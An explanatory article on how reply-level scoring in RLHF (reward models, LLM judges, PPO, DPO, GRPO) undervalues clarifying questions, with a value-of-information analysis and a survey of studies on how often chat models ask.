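# Why judging each reply alone discourages clarifying questions, and how to reward later outcomes

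## How a language model's replies are scored in training

A chat model is a large language model that holds a conversation with a user. The user sends a message, the model responds, and this continues until the user has what they wanted or gives up. Each message is a turn, and the model's turns are its replies.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The model can then continue a passage, but it hasn't learned to answer a user. Everything after that is called post-training, and it turns the model into an assistant. In much of post-training, the model writes a reply, a person or another model scores it, and an algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each reply is usually scored by itself, before the user has reacted to it.

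Scoring a reply as soon as it is given works well enough for a request like "translate this paragraph", since the reply itself provides all the help. Other replies, such as a question about what the user meant, an objection to a shaky plan, or a hint to a student who wanted the solution, help little or not at all until later. Immediate scoring tends to favour an immediate answer over all of these, and some recent research tries to score a reply by what it leads to instead.

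### Underspecified requests and clarifying questions

Suppose a user types "Who is the richest club in the championship?" The question doesn't specify a season, though it looks complete at first. "The championship" could be the second tier of English football or another competition, and "richest" could refer to yearly revenue or the owner's fortune. The taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) covers all of these gaps. An expected component may be missing, a word or name may refer to several things, or an expression may have a clear general meaning but an exact reading that depends on perspective or level of detail.

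A request is underspecified when it lacks information the model needs to do what the user wants. Such requests are common in real use, according to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper on coding assistants. A model that acts on one can waste computation or fail the task.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a paper about AI agents that research a topic and write it up, sorts the possible reactions into "unaware", "assume" and "ask". An unaware model names a club with no sign of having noticed the gap. A model that assumes states its interpretation, for instance that the question is about English football and annual revenue, and then answers on that basis. A model that asks replies with a clarifying question, which requests the missing information before, or instead of, answering, such as "Do you mean the English second division, and do you want revenue or the owner's wealth?"

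A clarifying question is valuable because the user's answer makes a better reply possible. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces this idea back through older research on interactive systems and adds that an answer can also make a further question worth asking. For example, once the user has said "the English one", it may make sense to ask which season. So the benefit of a first question can come several turns later, and it depends on the model using what it learns sensibly.

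### Preference data

Nobody can write a formula for a good conversational reply, so developers collect people's comparisons of replies. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a textbook account of it. An annotator reads a conversation so far and two or more candidates for the next reply, ideally written by the model in training or a closely related one, and says which is better. The method works in large part because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

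Some interfaces have annotators compare two replies on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, annotators ranked four to nine replies per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The training algorithm usually receives only pairs, each with one reply marked as chosen and the other as rejected. These labels are relative, so a chosen reply can be wrong if the rejected one was worse.

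Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that in standard data collection, annotators see the conversation history and rank only the options for the next assistant turn. An annotator choosing between a reply that names a club and one that asks which championship the user means never sees how the conversation would have continued after either reply.

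Data from long conversations mostly doesn't fix this. Lambert reports that annotators usually give a preference only at the last prompt of a conversation. Where they label every reply, the conversation continues from the chosen one, so the rejected reply never gets a continuation. Developers then commonly "unroll" the conversation for training, making each labelled turn a separate example with everything before it as the prompt. A chat with five labelled replies becomes five examples. The user's reaction to the first reply appears only as context for later replies and doesn't affect how the first one scored.

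Another open question, which Lambert credits to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the replies. Separating the roles guards against sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter or agree with the person they are talking to. But a labeller who did not write the prompt has no private knowledge of what the writer meant, which is what they need to judge replies to an underspecified request. Lambert also thinks the separation makes it impractical to collect multi-turn conversations, because somebody has to keep the conversation going in real time.

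### Reward models and LLM judges

Training calls for far more scores than annotators can supply, so developers train a stand-in. A reward model is a language model with a small extra output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and a reply. The usual way of fitting one rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

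P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If replies A and B have equal scores, the annotator is expected to pick either with equal probability. If A scores 2 points higher, the annotator is expected to pick it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across the pairs. Because this formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other replies.

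The reward model scores a reply using the same information the annotator saw, which is the conversation history and that one reply. If annotators did not consider what a reply would lead to, the reward model cannot learn about it from their labels.

An alternative is to prompt an existing language model, called an LLM judge, to compare the replies. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an early and influential test of chat models. The judge is to pick the assistant that "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better", weighing helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It does not consider the user's next message. LLM judges are popular because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. AI labels are generally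 more consistent than human labels but also more biased, so a judge that is biased against some kind of reply will apply that bias across the whole dataset.

A newer variant gives the judge a rubric, a checklist written for the particular prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt requests five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, and the first item on the checklist is whether the reply includes exactly five. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result without a judge. This approach has taken up a growing share of post-training since 2024, and preference training is now one of several stages.

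A person, a reward model or an LLM judge can score a reply given only the conversation before it. We call any scorer that does this a "reply-level judge."

### PPO, DPO and GRPO

Developers mostly use three algorithms to train the model on these scores. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and another network predicts the reward. PPO makes words more likely when they led to more reward than predicted, and it limits the size of each update so that the model changes gradually.

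Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of replies to the same prompt and compares each reply's score with the group's average, so it doesn't need the predicting network.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the labelled pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the original model. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the main practical difference between the two methods is that PPO learns from replies the current model has just produced, while DPO learns from a fixed set generated beforehand.

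All three algorithms take the scores or labels as given, so a developer can change what a score measures and keep the same algorithm.

### What a score covers

The most common choice is to score one reply. The judge looks at the history and the candidate, and gives a verdict.

A judge can also score a reply together with what follows it. Zhang and colleagues propose doing this with labels they call double-turn preferences. The annotator answers the clarifying question, reads the model's next reply, and only then says whether the question or a direct answer worked better. The label still compares two candidate replies at the same point in the conversation, but the annotator bases it on what each one led to.

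A score can also cover a whole conversation. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) defines a conversation-level reward that combines success at the user's task with the user's experience, including how much they had to read and write. In commercial settings, the score may come from an event such as a completed task, a resolved issue or a purchase (*Iterative Policy Optimization*, 2025), which may become known only after a later message from the customer. Such a score is close to what people care about, but it does not show which turn was responsible for the outcome. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment.

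A conversation may not score well as a whole even if each reply does. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to write an engaging article. A model might draft an introduction when asked for one, and later a list of conclusions. Each could be helpful on its own, but the user could still end up with an article whose parts don't fit together.

### A conversation as a series of decisions

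Reinforcement learning, the field that PPO comes from, has precise terms for describing choices whose rewards come later. Lambert introduces them with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. If the room is at 65°F and warms slowly, switching the heater on earns 0 at the next step, and so does leaving it off. The two actions have the same immediate reward and differ only in later rewards.

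In a conversation, the state s is the history up to and including the user's latest message. Some papers condense this history, as in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), where the states are summaries of the conversation. The action a is the model's entire reply, and the policy is the probability the model assigns to each possible reply in each state. After the reply, the conversation transitions to a new state, s′, which includes the user's next message. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) stresses that this transition is random, because users can respond differently to the same reply.

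The return is the total reward from some point onwards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return after giving reply a in state s and continuing the conversation. The value of a state, V(s), is the average of Q over the replies the model might give. If the only reward is a conversation-level reward given at the end, with no discounting, the value of a reply is the expected reward after giving it.

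This value depends on the reply's wording, how the user responds, and how the model handles later turns. Because the user's response matters, researchers who want to estimate the value often use simulated users. The model's later turns matter because a clarifying question such as "Which championship do you mean?" is worth little if the model will ignore the answer.

Action values also split neatly in two:

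Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

The first term is the immediate reward for the reply. The second is the expected value of the situation the reply creates, and the user's next message affects the total only through this term.

In Lambert's comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning, standard RLHF treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode. The next prompt comes from a dataset, so the reply doesn't affect it. This is called a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where one pull of the lever doesn't affect the next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the bandit view as having no state space and no transition function, only a set of possible responses to a prompt and a reward for each. If a chat is split into five training examples, training on them this way amounts to solving five unrelated problems, even though the second prompt exists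 only because of the first reply.

PPO's predicting network estimates future reward word by word, but only up to the end of the reply, so "future reward" here doesn't include the rest of the conversation. This simplification matters little within a reply, because the result of adding a word to a text is entirely predictable, but the user's next message is not predictable in that way.

A reply-level score can still reflect later turns. If annotators could foresee how the user would respond to each candidate and what the model would do next, and labelled accordingly, r(s, a) would equal the action value. Picking the best-scored reply at each turn would then take the future into account without any change to the algorithm. How far real scores fall short of this depends on how well a judge who has seen only the history can imagine the rest of the conversation.

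## Why a question loses to a guess when each reply is scored alone

Suppose a user asks, "Who won last year's football championship?" Zhang and colleagues use the ambiguity of "football" as their main example, and the GPT-4 and Gemini replies they show both assume one meaning of the word. Say there is a 0.6 chance that the user means American football and a 0.4 chance that they mean soccer. Once the model knows the sport, it names the right winner 90% of the time. A correct answer is worth 1 to the user, and a wrong answer or one about the other sport is worth 0. Having to read and answer a clarifying question subtracts 0.1 from that value.

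If the model guesses American football, the user gets what they wanted only when both the guess and the answer are right, so guessing is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the model asks which sport the user means, it learns the sport before answering, so asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80.

A reply-level judge sees the same request and doesn't know which sport the user meant. The guess looks like a complete answer to a natural reading of the request. If the judge looks up the winner, the guess is right 90% of the time, so it scores about 0.9 on average. The question names no winner, so it gets no credit for correctness. A judge might give it some credit for being sensible, but that credit would have to exceed 0.9 for the question to rank above the guess, as it should.

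### The ask-or-guess rule

Let a be the model's accuracy once it knows the reading, p the probability of the likeliest reading, and c the cost of a question to the user. Guessing is worth ap and asking is worth a − c, so the model should ask when

a(1 − p) > c.

In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, well above the 0.1 penalty for asking. With the same accuracy and penalty, asking remains the better choice until the model assigns about 89% probability to one sport. Accuracy matters because a question helps only through the answer that follows. A model that was right 20% of the time would gain 0.08 from asking, less than the penalty. And if the model answered about American football whatever the user replied, asking would be worth only 0.44.

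The quantity on the left is the value of information, a concept from 1960s decision theory. It is the expected value of the best decision after learning something, minus the value of the best decision now. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to language-model agents. For each candidate question, the agent averages the value of its best action over the possible answers, then subtracts the value of acting immediately and the cost of asking. It asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts. Before the cost of asking is subtracted, the value of information is never negative for an agent that decides well, because it can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway.

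A question's value of information is different from how much it reduces uncertainty. Suppose the sport was clear but the user could have meant either of two seasons, and the same club had won both. Asking which season would remove all the uncertainty but have no value, because the answer would be the same. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this difference matters. Its method, REVOIR, requires no training. A language model lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answers to candidate questions, and estimates how good the next reply would be in each case. On ambiguous factual questions, with another language model playing the user, two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR in correctness, but with GPT-5.4-mini they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times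 as many questions.

The rule leaves out the option of answering every reading. In the football example, naming both winners would probably beat asking, since the user only has to read one extra sentence. Asking becomes more attractive when covering every reading would take several essays or programs. People seem to make this trade-off too. In an experiment in *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 participants chose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" Participants who were unsure of the customer's preference asked about it more often when the list of options was long. Uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked when the list was short, and they tended to list everything.

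A second experiment varied the cost of mistakes, from opening the wrong kitchen cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated how likely they were to ask on a scale from 0 to 100. Having two possible actions instead of one raised the rating by about 20 points, while a third made no further difference. Higher stakes added about 4 points. So people respond to both uncertainty and cost, though less finely than they would if they followed the formula.

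### When the user can correct a wrong guess

So far a wrong guess has ended the conversation. In a chat, the user can reply "No, I meant soccer" and get another answer. Let d be the cost to the user of reading the wrong answer and correcting it. If the user always does so, guessing is worth a − (1 − p)d, because the user eventually gets an answer to the right question and pays d only when the guess was wrong. Asking is still worth a − c, so it now wins only if

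(1 − p)d > c.

The strongest argument for answering first is that a question burdens the user every time, while a correction does so only when the guess is wrong. If the two are equally burdensome, the model should always guess. In the example, if a question and a correction each subtract 0.1, guessing is worth 0.86 and asking 0.80. Asking becomes worthwhile only when a correction subtracts more than 0.25, two and a half times as much as a question.

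Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran their experiment with and without corrections. With a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct it, and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. The other methods didn't adapt, and their totals rose.

The argument for guessing depends on the user noticing the mistake. Someone who wants a soccer result will notice the name of an American football team, but may not notice that a financial summary used the wrong definition of revenue. If the user catches a wrong guess with probability q, and otherwise leaves with a useless answer, the condition for asking becomes

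(1 − p)[(1 − q)a + qd] > c.

When q is 0 this is the original rule, and when q is 1 it is the correction rule. If d is 0.1, answering first is better in the football example only if the user catches more than about 81% of wrong guesses. d can also be very high when the model takes actions as well as talking. For example, if the model deletes the wrong files, the user can't get them back by pointing out the misunderstanding.

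Preferring an immediate answer is therefore sometimes correct. But the reply-level judge in the example gives scores of 0.9 and 0 regardless of p, c, d and q, so it would favour the guess just as strongly if the two sports were equally likely and the mistake were irreversible.

### Where the judge goes wrong

The judge in the example makes two mistakes, and either alone would make the question lose. The table is based on the assumption that a wrong guess ends the conversation.

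| How the judge scores | Guess | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs both readings and considers later turns | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Weighs both readings but stops at the reply | 0.54 | 0 |
| Assumes American football but considers later turns | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Assumes American football and stops at the reply | 0.90 | 0 |

A judge who scores only the reply gives a clarifying question no credit, because its entire payoff comes later in the conversation. Even if the judge knows the request is ambiguous and marks the guess down for it, the guess still scores 0.54 and the question scores 0. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why annotators favour "complete but presumptuous answers" over clarifying questions, and therefore why chat models seldom ask them.

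The judge can also go wrong by assuming it knows what the user meant. An annotator who follows American football may never notice that "football" has another meaning. Even after thinking carefully about the later turns, this annotator sees the question as a needless delay before the same answer, and scores it 0.80 against 0.90 for the guess. The judge overvalues the guess by 0.36, which is the value of the information the question would have obtained. Asking annotators to think ahead won't fix this unless they also consider what else the user could have meant.

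Combining several annotators' labels can introduce the bias even when no annotator makes either mistake. Suppose five annotators look ahead correctly and judge as if they had written the request themselves. Three would have meant American football, so they value the guess at 0.9 and the question at 0.8, and slightly prefer the guess. The other two would have meant soccer, so they value the guess at 0 and the question at 0.8. The majority label marks the guess as chosen, although the question is worth 0.8 on average and the guess only 0.54. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on all five votes, split 60–40, would still score the guess about 0.4 points higher, because the votes record which reply each annotator prefers but not by how much.

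Reward modelling typically uses majority votes, which hide disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined that disagreement. Annotators diverged on 39% of the comparisons in one dataset and 24% in another, and about a fifth of the disagreements analysed involved an underspecified prompt. Reward models favoured one reply about as decisively when annotators had split as when they had agreed, even after training on every individual label. The researchers also found that LLM judges picked a winner when annotators had split, and could penalise a model for asking a clarifying question.

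Automatic answer checkers produce the bias in another way. A checker compares the reply with a reference answer, which in a sense already reflects the user's intent, so it won't reward an answer about the wrong sport. But a clarifying question doesn't match any reference answer, so it scores 0, while guesses still average 0.54. *SpeakRL* (2025), which trains models to ask, calls it uncertain whether simple outcome-based rewards can teach them to do so consistently. If the checker instead runs after the user replies and scores the model's final answer, the question can get some of the credit.

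### Adding up the scores

Adding up the scores of every reply in a conversation gives a question credit for the good answer after it, but doesn't fully solve the problem. Good replies can still make a poor conversation, as in the disjointed article that Wu and colleagues describe. In the football example, a conversation with a misunderstanding can even get the higher total.

Suppose the judge assumes whichever sport the reply or the conversation indicates. The question scores 0 and the answer after it scores 0.9, for a total of 0.9. A guess scores 0.9 immediately. If it was wrong, the user says so, and the model's second answer scores another 0.9. The total is then 1.8, so a wrong guess scores twice as much as asking. Averaging the scores doesn't help, since the conversation with the wrong guess averages 0.9 and the one with the question averages 0.45.

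The sum would work if the scores added up to the value the user got. A wrong guess would then earn 0, the corrected answer would earn 0.9, and each question or correction would subtract its penalty. The totals would match the values in the correction rule. Reinforcement learning over the whole conversation can pass later rewards back to earlier replies, but it can't fix scores that reward the model for a misunderstanding.

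Scoring each reply alone would also work if the scores equalled the action values, which here are 0.54 for the guess and 0.80 for the question. REVOIR estimates such values by simulating the user's answer, and Wu and colleagues' multiturn-aware reward likewise averages over possible continuations. A human overseer with enough foresight could do the same by approving replies based on their consequences.

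### Asking in mixed-initiative interfaces

Long before chat models existed, researchers worked out when software should ask the user a question. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out how a program and its user could share the initiative. Its test case was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

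Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if they don't. Suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 when wanted and 0 when unwanted. Doing nothing is worth 0.2 when the user wanted help and 1 when they didn't, and asking is worth 0.9 and 0.8 respectively. (These numbers are only illustrative.) With probability p that the user wants the service, the expected values are

- opening the calendar: p
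- doing nothing: 1 − 0.8p
- asking: 0.8 + 0.1p

LookOut should do nothing when p is below about 0.22, open the calendar when p is above about 0.89, and ask when p is in between. Users could set the values or the two thresholds themselves. The right thresholds also depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the program should require a higher p before opening one.

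Several of Horvitz's design principles correspond to terms in the ask-or-guess rule. A program should consider the burden of bothering the user needlessly (c), and designers should make poor guesses easy to reject or refine, which lowers d. LookOut chose to ask because asking had the highest expected value given its uncertainty, so it didn't need anyone to approve of its questions.

### Assistance games

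*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds a general theory around this uncertainty. It describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is. The robot updates its belief about what the reward might be as the human acts. Researchers now call such games assistance games. In the football example, the unknown reward corresponds to the sport the user cares about, and the model starts with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two sports.

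The robot in such a game does better when it knows what the human wants, so it has a reason to find out and the human has a reason to teach it, even though no part of the reward is for asking. In one of the paper's examples, a robot asks what the button with the steam symbol on a coffee machine does.

The paper's office-supplies example shows why a move with a lower immediate score can be better. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Making two staples is worth 1.02, and making one of each is worth 1.00. But if the robot infers from the two staples that the human mainly wants staples, it will make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot can infer that both matter and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains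 about 4 later, but scoring the first move alone would count only the loss.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) compares this approach with one in which a system learns what a person wants and then acts on it in a separate step. Rohin Shah explained the difference on the TalkRL podcast using the example of a robot baking a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. An assistive robot can make the crust, which is the same for every possible pie, then wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants, and finish the pie. The other system can't form that plan because it has to finish learning before it starts baking.

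Planning and learning together also helps a robot avoid pointless questions. In Shah's example, a robot designed only to learn its owner's preferences might ask where they would like to hide if aliens landed. An assistive robot wouldn't ask until aliens seemed likely. Shah also distinguishes between how developers train a system and how it behaves. Human feedback can train either kind of assistant, so RLHF doesn't have to produce a model that guesses, but it tends to when the feedback doesn't reward the later benefits of a question.

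Assistance games describe ideal behaviour, but that behaviour is hard to find when both the actions and the possible goals are expressed in ordinary language. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make the problem manageable by looking only one question ahead and assuming that the model will act once it has the answer. Their method accounts for the value of asking which sport the user meant, but not for the value of a question that helps mainly by revealing what to ask next.

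## What annotators and AI judges prefer, and how often models ask

The scores in the football example, 0.9 for the guess and 0 for the question, were illustrative. Real judges may give questions higher scores, and a model can also learn whether to ask from other parts of its training. Researchers have measured what judges prefer, what preference training changes and how often models ask, but mostly in separate experiments, so it is hard to say how much each affects the others.

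### How judges score clarifying questions

In *Diverging Preferences*, a study of disagreement between annotators, Zhang and colleagues used underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. They compared replies that asked for clarification with replies that named several readings and answered each. An LLM judge that scored one reply at a time gave the clarifying questions an average of 6.94 out of 10 and the replies covering several readings an average of 8.48.

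This gap doesn't quite show the bias, because neither type of reply guesses what the user meant, and covering every reading is sometimes better. It does show that an LLM judge can give a clarifying question a fairly good score, well above the 0 in the example.

The other measurement makes the right comparison, between questions and direct answers. WildBench is a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores replies to prompts from real users. The researchers used a reward model to find the 50 prompts whose replies were most likely to divide annotators, and read them. Eight were underspecified, and for six of those, one of the models had asked for clarification. The question lost in five of the six cases. However, a judge choosing at random would produce a result at least this lopsided against questions about 11% of the time. The prompts also aren't typical, because they were chosen as the most likely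 to divide annotators.

LLM judges penalized refusals, which also withhold an answer, just as heavily. For 21 of the 50 prompts, one reply complied and another refused, and the WildBench judge preferred the complying reply every time. Refusing differs from asking a clarifying question, but the pattern is consistent with a judge that rewards what a reply delivers immediately.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted questions in a much larger sample, from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset labelled by an AI model. Of the preferred replies, 13.77% contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the dispreferred ones. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the preference for replies without questions is mild. If whether one reply in a pair contained a question was independent of whether the other did, the reply with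 a question would have lost about 58% of the pairs where only one had a question.

The count included every kind of question, so an offer such as "Would you like an example?" at the end of a full answer counted as much as a request for missing information. It also didn't adjust for reply quality, so if weaker models asked more questions, their replies would have lost more often for reasons unrelated to the questions.

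Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that human annotators favour complete but presumptuous answers. This is plausible, but these figures don't test it, because all of the judges were AI models. The closest evidence comes from models that other researchers trained on human labels.

### What preference training changes

Shaikh and colleagues studied grounding, which is how people in a conversation make sure they understand each other. They looked at three kinds: clarifying questions about something the other person has said, follow-up questions that ask for more, and acknowledgements such as "I see".

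The researchers used 300 conversations, each involving a person in an expert role: an emotional supporter, an English teacher or someone persuading a stranger to donate to charity. At each of the expert's turns, they gave a model the same conversation history the expert had and asked it to write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the messages.

Human supporters asked clarifying questions in 3.05% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. Teachers asked them in 3.77% of theirs, and GPT-3.5 in 0.57%. Human supporters also asked more follow-up questions than the model, at 27.9% compared with 10.8%. Even good listeners seldom ask what someone means, so asking more isn't automatically better. The researchers therefore also measured whether the model asked at the same points as the human, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

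To see which stage of training was responsible, they trained a model themselves. They started with Mistral 7B, a small open model, and first trained it to imitate example replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then applied DPO using the UltraFeedback pairs. In each stage they saved ten versions of the model and had every version write supporters' messages.

Agreement with humans showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning. During DPO it declined for all three acts. Agreement correlated with training time at −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements. These correlations show that the decline was fairly steady, but not how large it was.

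Clarifying questions did not become less frequent. The fine-tuned model asked them in 0.47% of messages and the DPO model in 0.93%, a difference well within the margin of error. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0%, and acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. For clarifying questions, the experiment shows worse timing at most, and even that is hard to measure with so few of them.

The researchers also tested a family of Llama 7B models that others had trained on human feedback. The three acts became 7.0% less common on average after PPO and 12.1% less common after DPO, and agreement with humans fell by about 40% with either method. This indirectly suggests that human annotators' labels also teach models to presume understanding, although an average over three acts doesn't show how the rate of clarifying questions changed.

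The Mistral results also point to a cause other than preference training. The shortfall in clarifying questions (0.47% against 3.05% for humans) existed before any preference training, as did about two thirds of the final gap in follow-up questions. The fine-tuning data may explain this, because a model that learns to imitate conversations with few questions will seldom ask them. In UltraChat, the dataset used for fine-tuning, only 11.83% of examples contain any question from the assistant.

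The two causes could still have a common origin. ChatGPT wrote the conversations in UltraChat after it had already been through preference training. If reply-level judging taught ChatGPT not to ask clarifying questions, then models trained to imitate it would learn the same behavior without any preference training of their own. The Mistral experiment can't test this possibility.

### How often models ask

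Models from early 2026 still rarely asked clarifying questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, measured this with a benchmark called VagueBench. They started with over 100,000 queries to a commercial AI assistant and kept 4,930 that described in some detail what the user wanted. Language models labeled the goals and details in each query, then removed some of them to make two vaguer versions.

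Suppose the original request asks for a summary of an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The "intent-vague" version leaves out the goal but keeps the details: "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The "fully-vague" version is "Help me work on this article". The test set has 250 requests of each kind. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered with a question.

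| Model | Intent-vague | Fully-vague |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The highest figure, 10.8%, is 27 of 250 requests. Newer models may do better, but size alone doesn't seem to help much. GPT-oss-120B is about fifteen times the size of Llama-3.1-8B but asked only slightly more often.

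VagueBench is too strict in treating asking as the right response to every vague request. Anyone who wants five bullet points on an article's economic implications almost certainly wants a summary, so the ask-or-guess rule would favour writing one. Failing to ask about the fully vague requests is harder to excuse, because "work on this article" could mean summarise, translate or edit, and those tasks have little in common. Low rates of asking also appear outside VagueBench. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on only 5.1% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, an older collection of factual questions.

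Zhang and colleagues also tried a system prompt that encouraged Qwen3.5-27B to ask clarifying questions. It then asked on 38.4% of the intent-vague requests and 47.2% of the fully-vague ones, both higher than before. They take this as evidence that post-training had suppressed an ability the model already had. But the same prompt also raised its rate on complete requests from 1.6% to 42.8%, with little sign that the model could tell when a question was needed. After training on VagueBench data with the researchers' method, DialogGRPO, the same model asked on roughly 90% of the vague requests and 5% of the complete ones, which shows that it can learn the distinction.

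### Noticing that something is missing

A model might not ask a clarifying question because it doesn't detect the ambiguity, or because it detects it and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these cases using 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. They tested ten models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

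The real difference is probably smaller than this. The prompt in the second test instructed the models to answer, which discourages questions. In the first test, most models were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, because they tended to label too many questions ambiguous. A model that labels almost every question ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones even if it can barely distinguish them from clear ones. GPT-4 tended to label too few questions ambiguous. It caught at most 27% of the ambiguous questions and got about 90% of the clear ones right.

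Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. Average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, and the models asked clarifying questions even less often. Under the ask-or-guess rule, a model that answers more accurately gains more from learning what the user meant. The models should therefore have asked more often, unless the passages also showed which reading was more likely.

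Math problems give clearer evidence that models can notice missing information and still not ask about it. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, took complete problems and removed either the question or a fact needed to answer it. In one example, the model must find a bicycle's speed in inches per second without being told how fast it is going. The researchers tested five models that reason at length before replying, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The models asked for the missing information about 25% of the time when given only the problem, and about 50% of the time when the prompt told them to ask if they needed to.

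Unlike the prompted Qwen model, these models asked about few of the complete problems, at most 8% even with the instruction. The instruction therefore led to questions mostly where they were needed, as one would expect if the models had often detected the missing information without asking about it. But even with explicit permission to ask, they failed to do so on about half of the incomplete problems, so reluctance can't be the whole explanation.

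Models also wasted effort when they didn't ask. On the easier set of problems, when they tried to solve a problem despite a missing fact, their reasoning was 1.3 to 2.6 times as long as on complete problems.

### What guessing costs

These low rates probably matter, because models often fail to recover after an early guess, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. In one, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

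Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The model under test could answer, ask a question or discuss the problem at any point. On most tasks the researchers checked every answer it attempted and ended the conversation as a success at the first correct one, so an early wrong answer carried no direct penalty.

When the user gave the instruction in pieces over several messages, the average score across 15 models was 39% lower than when the user gave it all at once. Every model did worse, including the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The rewording accounted for little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the instruction into just two messages lowered performance.

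Most of the change was in reliability. Over ten runs of the same task, a model's best results were only 16% lower than with the full instruction, but the gap between its best and worst results more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but whether they succeeded depended on how the conversation went.

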